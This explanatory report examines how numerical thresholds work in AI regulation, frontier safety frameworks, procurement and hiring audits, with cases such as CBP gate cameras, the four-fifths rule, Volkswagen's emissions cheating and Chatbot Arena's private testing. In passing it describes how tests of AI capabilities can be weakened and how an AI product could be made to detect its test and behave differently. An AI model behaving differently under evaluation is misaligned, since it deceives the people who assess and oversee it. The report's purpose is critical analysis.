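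The draft that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss was prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a European standard still in preparation). The *AI trustworthiness framework* page from DIN, the German standards institute, lists its title as "Accuracy and robustness" and its starting date as May 2025. By July 2026 the committee had given the number to a different subject, since Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet, lists Part 2 as "Transparency".

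Accuracy is now covered in Part 4 (prEN 18229-4), whose title no longer mentions robustness. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, the document is "not specific to any particular sector", which makes a numerical minimum even less likely. DIN lists 4 August 2026 as the start date of its project on Part 4. Three days later, it published the draft of Part 3, on human oversight, for public comment, so the accuracy part seems to be well behind.

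The whole programme is late. The standards organisations missed their original deadline of April 2025. In a request dated 23 June 2025, the Commission gave them only ten weeks, until 31 August. In October CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an "exceptional and temporary measure" to speed up the work. By July 2026 they had published only one of the main standards for the Act, on quality management.

Legislators have postponed the high-risk rules, partly because of this delay. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education and law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026.

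If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. The full rules apply to that system only if its design changes significantly. The maker of a mediocre essay-marking program therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and avoid redesigning it afterwards.

### The case against vague standards

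Article 15 also requires robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions are less than ideal. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can test for robustness until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

Two studies tested programs that detect disease in medical images, both using the same general kind of neural network. The kidney cancer study attacked its program with tissue images that had been subtly altered to fool it. The tuberculosis study trained its program on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and also tested it on American ones. Both measured how far the same metric fell, but the two drops aren't comparable, because a program could withstand a change of country and fail against deliberate attacks, or the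 reverse. A developer that is free to choose which type of disturbance to test can therefore choose the one its product handles best.

Tamponi and colleagues warn that general standards could be "operationally meaningless" and lead to superficial compliance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues have the same concern about accuracy. They expect makers to use the kind of test researchers use to rank models, which is weak evidence of whether a product is good enough for a particular hospital. Outside auditors may not notice, because they often have limited access to the system.

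The legal status of harmonised standards makes this worry more serious. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a maker who follows a listed standard no longer has to defend its own method in detail. If the standard covers only procedure, a maker could gain that advantage with a carefully documented test and a poor result. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that the maker still has to satisfy the Act itself, so an authority could object that the performance level was too low.

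### The reply: numbers for each sector

Bisconti and Galisai defend general standards that contain no thresholds. They argue that a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in software that supports medical diagnosis. In their scheme, the general standard describes the test methods, and a separate "profile" for each sector adds the thresholds. A profile for medical triage could require a minimum sensitivity and specificity at stated disease rates, and confidence estimates that are reliable for every demographic group. A profile for railways could use the same methods with different figures.

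Tamponi and colleagues propose something similar, with a catalogue of likely disturbances for each field. They also suggest that the standards organisations keep a repository of recommended tests, to which makers could propose additions. This would help the standards keep up with the technology, but makers could propose tests that make their products look better than they are, so somebody independent would need to check the proposals.

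The critics and defenders therefore largely agree on the remedy, but it is unclear whether anyone will carry it out. The Commission's request permits specifications for particular sectors but requires them only where justified, and the committee hasn't yet finished the general standards. As Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge, splitting the work also creates a risk that the sector authority and the AI authority will each assume the other is checking.

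Sector regulators might be the first to set thresholds. The 2026 regulation lets the Commission limit parts of the AI Act, including Article 15, for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. For medical devices, this could put accuracy back under sector rules, where regulators have more experience with performance figures, as with COVID-19 tests.

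The Act also provides a basis for benchmarked thresholds, since it refers to the state of the art and Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. If every essay-marking program were tested on the same essays, an "appropriate" level could mean one close to what the good programs achieve. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues looked, it was unclear whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

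### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

Developers of the most capable models choose a different kind of threshold in their *frontier safety frameworks*. These documents set out which dangerous abilities a company tests its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

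These voluntary documents then became a basis for regulation. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds, but it doesn't set the thresholds. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to produce a similar framework. Signing brings less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, because the code gives no presumption of conformity.

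A developer that tests a chatbot for knowledge of biological weapons may prefer a poor score, because a high one brings expensive protections or delays the launch. The maker of an ordinary product, such as a fingerprint reader, wants a good score because it earns approval. If the chatbot's testers use weak prompts or give it too few attempts, it will look safer than it is, so the strictness of a limit on dangerous abilities depends on how hard testers try to find them.

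The developer can't test the danger directly, since that would mean letting someone try to build the weapon. Instead, it uses substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, and considers the danger ruled out if the model scores below a cut-off. Suppose experts answer 60% of such questions correctly and the developer sets its cut-off at 50%. A model that scores 35% probably can't replace an expert's advice, which gives the developer some reassurance. A model that scores 58% or 90% might be able to, so the developer loses that reassurance, but neither score shows that a beginner could follow the advice in a real laboratory.

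In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model had done so. Two months later, OpenAI made much the same decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's threshold, expressed in words, was whether the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It took the precautions without definitive evidence that the system could.

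Both decisions were cautious, and they show how a threshold can work without a precise measurement. But a company that relies on caution when its tests are inconclusive is using its own judgement, which could change when a competitor is about to release a stronger model.

### Why better trials don't settle it

Developers can measure the real danger more closely by giving people a difficult planning or laboratory task and letting only some of them use the model. These trials are slow and expensive, so the groups are usually small. Suppose a developer decides that a model is too dangerous if it doubles the success rate. Five of the 20 people without the model succeed, and eight of the 20 with it do. The success rate is then 1.6 times as high with the model (40% compared with 25%), which is below the cut-off.

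This result proves very little. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.6 to 4, so the model could lower people's success rate or quadruple it. With 200 people in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from about 1.2 to 2.1, which still wouldn't quite rule out a doubling.

A developer that acts only when the measured ratio reaches 2 will therefore often miss a dangerous model, while one that acts whenever the upper bound reaches 2 will put protections on many harmless models. This is again the choice between consumer's risk and producer's risk, but here many of the people who bear the consumer's risk have never used the product.

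### Tests that wear out

A cut-off can also lose its use because models improve so quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. It calls this the model's *time horizon*. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, but on a new and harder set of tasks, so the two figures give only a rough idea of the growth.

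Suppose a developer promises extra protections once its model can complete eight-hour research tasks half the time, and its test includes tasks of up to 32 hours. A model with a two-hour horizon would need two doublings to reach that threshold, which would take about seven months at METR's rate. Seven months after that, a new model will complete half of the longest tasks. The test will then do little to distinguish that model from its successors, although the difference between them could matter a great deal for safety.

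Scores also become hard to interpret near the top of a test. If one model completes 96 of 100 tasks and the next completes 98, chance or a few badly written tasks could easily explain the gap. METR finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so comparing models with those people no longer helps either.

The obvious solution is a harder test, but making one takes a lot of work. Timing three people on each of 50 tasks that take about 27 hours means paying for some 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's time. If the test takes six months to prepare, time horizons will more than triple in the meantime. Testers therefore have to aim well beyond what current models can do and guess which abilities will matter.

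METR's rate comes mainly from software tasks, and other abilities may improve more slowly. For example, helping someone grow a virus depends on practical knowledge that is hard to check automatically. But this also makes the ability harder to measure, so a developer might not notice that a model had crossed a biological threshold until long afterwards.

### From cut-offs to risk reports

Anthropic's policy originally defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, instead consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals for Anthropic's own work, and regular "Risk Reports". The notes on the old safety levels are in an appendix.

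Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty in measuring capability thresholds, particularly in biology, according to AINews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports external review*. AINews also reports that Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months describing what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections are in place. Outside experts must review the report under certain conditions.

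The change had other reasons besides measurement. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite explains that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts", and is wary of commitments to pause alone while other developers make no similar promise. A fixed cut-off can cause this kind of distortion. If a policy requires a particular protection at a particular score, staff may spend months on it even after they come to think a different risk is more urgent.

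In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. GovAI concludes that being honest about constraints is better, on balance, than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It adds that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

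Both points seem right, because a cut-off is both a measurement and a promise. It was becoming less useful as a measurement, so replacing it with a fuller account of the evidence makes sense. But it also let outsiders know in advance what the company would do, so they could notice if it did something else. A Risk Report gives them more information but less to hold the company to, since the company decides whether the risk is acceptable after seeing the results. Britain's audit of detection software similarly grades evidence instead of setting a maximum error rate.

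Much then depends on the reviewers. Under version 3.2, of April 2026, Anthropic still selects them, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request a review and can approve the selection. This gives the reviewers some distance from the managers who want to release a model, though they are still less independent than an outside regulator would be.

The policy also changes quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. In April the company had revised the roadmap because it had met two of the goals it had set for itself. Frequent revision keeps a policy up to date with the models, but a threshold gives the public weak protection if the developer can change it between models.

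Under SB 53, California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework. A broken promise to add new protections at a score of 50% is much easier to prove than a broken promise to add them "when the risk is significant", so the law gives cautious developers a reason to remove numbers from their frameworks. But a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons, so outsiders can at least see when a number has been removed.

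## How do numbers work in public procurement and hiring software?

A public buyer can set a pass mark for a single job, while a regulator's has to suit every customer of a product. For example, a hospital that wants software to sort referral letters can test each bidder's program on a few thousand of last year's letters, which are a suitable test set at least until the letters change. The hospital can then write the required result into the contract and withhold payment if the program falls short.

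Germany's criteria for rapid COVID-19 tests were purchasing thresholds. They determined which tests the health system would pay for, not which ones could be sold.

A contract only enforces a number if the penalty for missing it is large enough. Suppose bidders compete on promised accuracy, and the contract deducts £20,000 from a £1 million fee for each percentage point below the promise. A bidder that expects to reach 92% can promise 97%, win the contract and lose only £100,000. Testing the programs before choosing a winner makes such promises riskier, but testing doesn't help if the buyer drops its own requirement, as the US border agency did.

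### Facial recognition at the departure gate

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses facial recognition to confirm that foreign visitors have left the country. A camera photographs passengers as they board, and software compares each picture with photographs of the people booked on the flight. A match lets CBP record a departure as "confirmed" instead of "reported" by the airline.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) set three requirements and had a separate division of the agency test them at airports in May and June 2019. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the results in *Facial Recognition Technology*.

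| | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers correctly matched | At least 90% | 98% |
| Travellers wrongly matched | At most 0.1% | 0.0092% |
| Covered travellers photographed | At least 97% | About 80% |

The software's error rate was well below the limit on wrong matches, which is stricter than it looks because it applies to a whole search rather than to each comparison. For a flight with 200 people in the gallery, one error per 1,000 travellers is roughly one per 200,000 comparisons, 20 times stricter than NIST's limit for online identity checks.

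But both accuracy figures cover only the people the cameras photographed. Of every 1,000 travellers the programme was meant to cover, it photographed about 800 and correctly matched about 784, or 78% of the total. A system that only just met the requirements would have photographed 970 and matched 873. The programme therefore beat its matching requirement by eight percentage points but confirmed fewer departures than the requirements implied. Even perfect matching software would have fallen short, because it could have matched only the 800 travellers photographed.

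The missing fifth of travellers was not a random sample. Some cameras failed or had the wrong settings, but airline staff also skipped families and people in wheelchairs to speed up boarding. The 98% figure is weak evidence of how well the system would have matched those people. CBP found in its own analysis that demographic differences had a negligible effect on matching, but it had no data on race or ethnicity.

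GAO's staff watched five flights at three airports. On one flight, the system failed to match about a quarter of the travellers, even after repeated attempts, because of camera and lighting problems. CBP checked two randomly chosen flights per airport per week, so a fault at one terminal could last for days or weeks before anyone noticed.

The leaders of the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, approved full deployment of the system in December 2019 despite the missed requirement. The department's testing director had also objected that the system brought no clear, measurable benefit to CBP's work at airports. He would normally have called such a system "not operationally effective", but he created a new category, "potential to be operationally effective", because better departure records could help to identify people who overstay their visas.

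GAO recommended a plan to reach 97%, and the department agreed. CBP then removed the requirement. According to the follow-up notes in GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020), CBP had written it in 2017, when it thought it might own and run the cameras itself. The airlines ended up running them, and in November 2022 the department approved a new requirements document without the photo target. GAO closed its recommendation as "not implemented". CBP's reasons, as GAO reported in July 2022 testimony, were that airlines take part voluntarily and that the agency doesn't have the staff to watch every gate.

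Those are fair reasons not to hold CBP's own staff to 97%. They also show that a buyer's number needs a contract to enforce it, since no contract obliged the airlines to photograph everybody. But CBP could have replaced the target with a lower one, or with a target for the share of all covered travellers whom the system matched, instead of having no target. It can probably work out that share, because it now produces automatic reports with passenger counts and match rates.

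Officials quote the matching rate. VentureBeat's *U.S. Homeland Security has used facial recognition on over 43.7 million people* reports that a CBP official said the algorithm was 97% to 98% accurate, and contrasts this with 85% in a watchdog's 2018 report. The two figures show progress only if both were calculated over the same group, either everyone who boarded or everyone photographed.

### Federal rules for buying AI

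Two 2025 memos from the White House budget office govern how most federal agencies buy and use AI. The purchasing memo, M-25-22, applies to invitations to bid issued after 1 October 2025. Contracts must cover performance validation and testing before the award and let the agency regularly monitor the system's performance and risks, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. JD Supra adds that the memo recommends describing the outcome an agency needs instead of listing detailed specifications, and tying payments to measured quality.

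The companion memo, M-25-21, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses. These include testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continued monitoring, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must publish the waiver.

None of these requirements includes a figure, so each agency has to decide what result is good enough. That is sensible for rules that cover everything from chatbots to border cameras, but it lets an agency choose a low number or, like CBP, abandon a high one. The rules also exclude national security systems, and the purchasing memo leaves out AI embedded in common commercial products whose main purpose is something else, according to Thomson Reuters' *OMB issues first Trump 2.0 era requirements* (2025).

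IEEE 3119, a procurement standard from the engineering association IEEE, guides public buyers through the purchase of an AI system, from defining the problem and questioning vendors to monitoring the contract. Buyers who follow it still have to choose the pass mark themselves.

### The four-fifths rule

American employers have had a number for hiring decisions since long before they had hiring software. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, and three other federal bodies adopted joint guidelines on tests and other ways of selecting staff. Under the guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". If an employer selects 40% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants, the *impact ratio* is:

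impact ratio = 30% / 40% = 0.75

This is below 0.8, so the agencies might investigate. The employer would have reached 0.8 by selecting 32% of the women.

The four-fifths rule began as a guide for enforcement, and the EEOC has called it "merely a rule of thumb", but it has since become a target. *Null Compliance* (2024) explains that employers and software developers have strong reasons to aim for 0.8 because reaching it reduces their risk of scrutiny. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) adds that the rule has widely shaped how auditors assess hiring algorithms.

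An employer that reaches 0.8 can still be found liable for discrimination, and one that falls short isn't automatically liable. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, applicants can sue over *disparate impact*, where a seemingly neutral practice falls more harshly on one group. They must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business, but the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

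One reason is that the ratio ignores sample size. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply, and a program gives each a 40% chance of being selected. The ratio will fall below 0.8 by luck more than a third of the time. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, selection rates of 40% and 34% give a ratio of 0.85, which satisfies the rule even though a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to luck.

The rule is also lenient towards software that rejects few applicants. If a program rejects 2% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, the selection rates are 98% and 80%. The program passes with a ratio of 0.82, even though it rejects Black applicants at ten times the rate of white applicants.

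### The same program, different applicants

A vendor can't truthfully promise that its program will meet the four-fifths rule everywhere, because the ratio between groups' selection rates depends on who applies. Suppose a program selects 60% of experienced applicants and 20% of inexperienced ones, and treats men and women with the same experience alike. At company A, half of the male applicants and half of the female applicants are experienced, so the program selects 40% of each. At company B, three-quarters of the men but only a quarter of the women are experienced, so it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women. The ratio there is 0.6, below the 0.8 the rule requires.

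| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |
| Company B | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Both, with nine-tenths of them from A | 41% | 39% | 0.95 |

The last row matters because employers often rent the same program from one vendor, and New York City lets them combine their data for an audit if each contributes some. Company B could then publish 0.95 for a program that gives 0.60 on its own applicants.

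The ratio is popular partly because it is easy to calculate. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that calculating it doesn't require knowing which applicants would have been good at the job. For the same reason, a good ratio doesn't show that the program chose well. A program that picked 40% of each group at random would score a perfect 1.0.

*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests decisions more directly by giving AI agents invented profiles with names that suggest a particular group. If changing only the name changes the decision, the name must have caused it, which a ratio can't establish. The benchmark also tests whether agents ask for additional information more often when a candidate seems to belong to a particular group. These tests are meant to be run before deployment and can't replace a ratio calculated from an employer's real applicants,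 who differ in more than their names.

### New York's audits without a pass mark

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have an independent auditor review certain hiring and promotion software every year. They must publish the impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied. The idea is that applicants will avoid employers with poor results, and that employers will want to avoid embarrassment.

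For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found audit reports from only 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits from roughly the first 16 months of the law. They found 116, which covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500.

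We can't tell from those numbers how often employers broke the law, because it covers a program only if the output replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Two companies could use the same program, and only the one that relied on it more would need an audit. Of 26 employers who answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

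Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many of the programs on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because the city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. So although the law sets no pass mark, it seems to have produced published ratios that are mostly above 0.8, at least partly because employers with bad results don't post them.

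Published ratios can also look better than they should because applicants often don't state their sex or race. Suppose an employer selects 200 of 500 men and 170 of 500 women, for a ratio of 0.85. It also selects 30 of 100 applicants whose sex it doesn't know. If those 30 were all men and the 70 rejected were all women, the true ratio would be 0.69. That is the worst case, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a violation of the rule.

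For programs that score applicants, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top scorers needs a different comparison. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, half of each group could score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1.0, while men take 80 of the top 100 places. If the employer interviews those 100, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.25.

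After auditing the city department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the department handled complaints and found its compliance reviews inaccurate.

### The federal government turns against its own guidelines

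The four-fifths rule has lost much of its federal support. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argues that liability based on outcomes alone pushes employers to base decisions on race. It would let an employer defend a practice by showing that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, without the detailed validation studies that the guidelines require.

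This objection is valid for any target for outcomes. An employer with selection rates of 40% and 30% can reach 0.8 by moving two more people per hundred from the second group up the list, without examining why the program ranked them lower. But looking only at intent can miss requirements that exclude a group for little reason. In the 1971 case that established disparate-impact liability, a power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither had much to do with performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, yet the requirements kept Black workers out. A hiring program can find and use such a requirement without anyone at the company knowing.

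Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims. Those claims will mostly have to come from applicants because, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports, the EEOC has decided to stop investigating disparate impact. The commission's only Democratic appointee objected, citing the growing use of AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

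The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. The proposal had reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The four-fifths rule therefore remains in the guidelines, although the EEOC no longer uses it to open investigations. New York employers covered by Local Law 144 must still publish the ratio.

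## How can a product pass without being good enough?

Anyone who has to reach a pass mark may come to treat it as a target, as employers did with the four-fifths rule. In the 1970s, two scholars described what tends to happen next.

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed, when writing about monetary policy, that any pattern seen in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it" for control. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes him and explains that people change their conduct once they know that somebody will use their data to control them. The popular version, that a measure stops being any good once it becomes a target, is stronger than Goodhart's claim, because he described a tendency and a measure can keep some of its value under pressure.

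The psychologist Campbell (1976) claimed in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* that the more heavily a decision relies on a number, the more pressure people feel to corrupt that number, and the more likely it is to distort the process it was supposed to monitor.

AI programs that do well on one set of X-rays usually do well on others, because the same ability helps with both. If a sale depends on one set, a developer can work on things that help with that set alone, and the score then becomes a weaker guide to performance on other X-rays, as Goodhart predicted. Campbell's distortion occurs when work to raise the score makes the product worse for its users.

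A maker that gets a poor product through a test may have committed fraud, by hiding something or knowingly giving false results. It may instead have optimised lawfully, using freedom that the rules allow, such as choosing its own test images. Or it may have fooled itself, because an honest team that tries 50 variants and keeps the one with the best score can easily forget that luck contributed to that score. Buyers get the same product whatever the motive, but prosecution deters only fraud, and tighter rules won't help a team that doesn't know it has a problem.

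### Waiting times in English hospitals

In the early 2000s the British government gave every public health organisation in England a yearly star rating based largely on a few key targets. It published the ratings, and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs, a system Bevan and Hood call "targets and terror".

The reported figures improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004. By March 2003, hardly anyone in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, the shares waiting that long were 10%, 16% and 22%.

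Some of the reported improvement wasn't real. Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and investigators found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit. In such a service, recorded times clustered at eight minutes instead of tailing off smoothly. Emergency patients had to get a hospital bed within 12 hours, so some hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while officials were measuring performance.

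In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. Patients may misremember their waits, but the gap is probably too wide for that to explain all of it.

The targets also did some good. *New Zealand's emergency department target* reports that many commentators credit the English target with considerable improvements in the quality and speed of emergency care. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the reported progress was real, because nobody systematically audited the data. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* reports that the government raised the four-hour target to 98% of patients by 2005, cut it to 95% in 2010 and made it one of several indicators in 2011.

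Bevan and Hood also describe a "ratchet effect" from Soviet planning. Officials based next year's target on last year's output, so a factory manager who could easily beat the target had a reason not to. A benchmarked threshold could have the same effect if leading makers expect their own results to raise the next pass mark, although competition for customers gives them a reason to improve those results.

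### Choosing which cases count

Makers of AI products have at least eight ways to raise a result without improving the product to match.

| What the maker does | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| Tests on easy cases | A test on cases that somebody else picks |
| Leaves failures out of the count | A count of every case the system should have handled |
| Narrows the declared purpose | A comparison with how customers use the product |
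| Switches to a kinder metric | The raw counts, from which anyone can calculate other metrics |
| Uses one operating point for the test and another in service | A repeat of the test at the setting customers use |
| Submits a special version | A test of a copy bought in the ordinary way |
| Tests many versions and reports the best | A register of all tests, and fresh data for the chosen version |
| Trains on the test | New questions of the same kind |

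A maker who picks easy test cases can pass without improving the product. The German institutes that retested COVID-19 antigen tests suspected makers of doing this by using samples that contained a lot of virus. English ambulance services had a similar freedom, because the rules for what counted as a life-threatening call were loose. The share of calls they put in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Services that far apart were not being measured on comparable sets of calls, though the spread doesn't prove that any of them bent the definition to suit the target.

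A product can pass because its failures are left out of the count, even when the test cases are fair. Some English hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of treating them within four hours. A patient who spent two hours in the ambulance and three inside would have counted as a success despite waiting five hours. The American border agency's 98% matching rate similarly left out travellers whom no camera had photographed, though nothing suggests that the agency meant to inflate the rate.

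A maker can also remove hard cases through the instructions for use. Suppose a program finds 93% of tuberculosis cases in patients with no other lung disease, but only 70% in the rest. The program meets a 90% threshold if the maker declares it suitable only for the first group. A clinic that ignores this restriction will find about 87% of cases if a quarter of its tuberculosis patients have another lung disease. The restriction is good safety advice if customers follow it, so the declaration alone doesn't show whether the maker is being careful or evasive.

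Evidence that AI makers do this deliberately is weak. New York's hiring law makes it possible, since an employer can avoid an audit by treating its program as a minor factor in decisions. People outside a measure's scope can be harmed, as happened at an English hospital that met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

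### A kinder metric

*Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes makers who report the metrics on which a program looks fair and hide the others. Its main example is COMPAS, a program that helps American courts decide whether a defendant awaiting trial is too dangerous to release. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, because it wrongly rated them high-risk more often than it did white defendants. Northpointe, the maker, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups.

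A program can have the same recall and precision in two groups but a much higher false positive rate in one of them. Suppose a program that predicts reoffending has 70% recall and 60% precision in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The program flags 583 people, including 233 of the 500 who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is 47%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The program flags 350 people, including 140 of the 700 who don't reoffend, so its false positive rate is 20%.

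When base rates differ between two groups, an imperfect program can't have the same precision, recall and false positive rate for both, so Northpointe's choice of metric wasn't necessarily a trick. "Hacking" seems fair only if a maker calculates several metrics and publishes the most flattering one.

### Volkswagen's two settings

A product that can run at two settings may pass a test at one and be used at the other. When British police chiefs went back to a looser setting for their face search, error rates measured at the stricter setting no longer described the system. The police weren't gaming a test, whereas Volkswagen used two settings to deceive regulators.

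In 2006 Volkswagen engineers began to design a diesel engine for stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, those involved realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough people would buy, so they decided to use software to cheat the emissions test.

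In the official emissions test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from the car's speed, steering wheel position, engine running time and air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

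Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. Around 2012 some of them developed hardware failures, and engineers suspected that the test mode was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. Volkswagen responded by improving the deception so that a car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. It installed the change in existing cars through an update that it described as a repair.

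Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by testing cars on the road with portable equipment, and published their results in March 2014. Regulators then questioned Volkswagen for about 18 months, and the company gave false explanations until it admitted the truth in September 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil penalties.

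Repeating the official test on more cars would have revealed nothing, because the software in every car would have detected it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) responded by adding tests designed to find such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. A maker could build an AI product to detect its test in much the same way, for example if the tester always used the same published images.

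### Many versions on a chatbot ranking

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site turns these votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beats whom. On the usual scale for such scores, the chance that model A beats model B is:

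chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means that voters prefer A about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points means about 52%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests between 243 models and found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions and Google tested ten. Including versions tested for a separate ranking of models that handle images, Meta's total was 43.

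A company that can test several versions of a model and publish only the best score will tend to publish one that is too high, even if the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four models from other companies or laboratories scored between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

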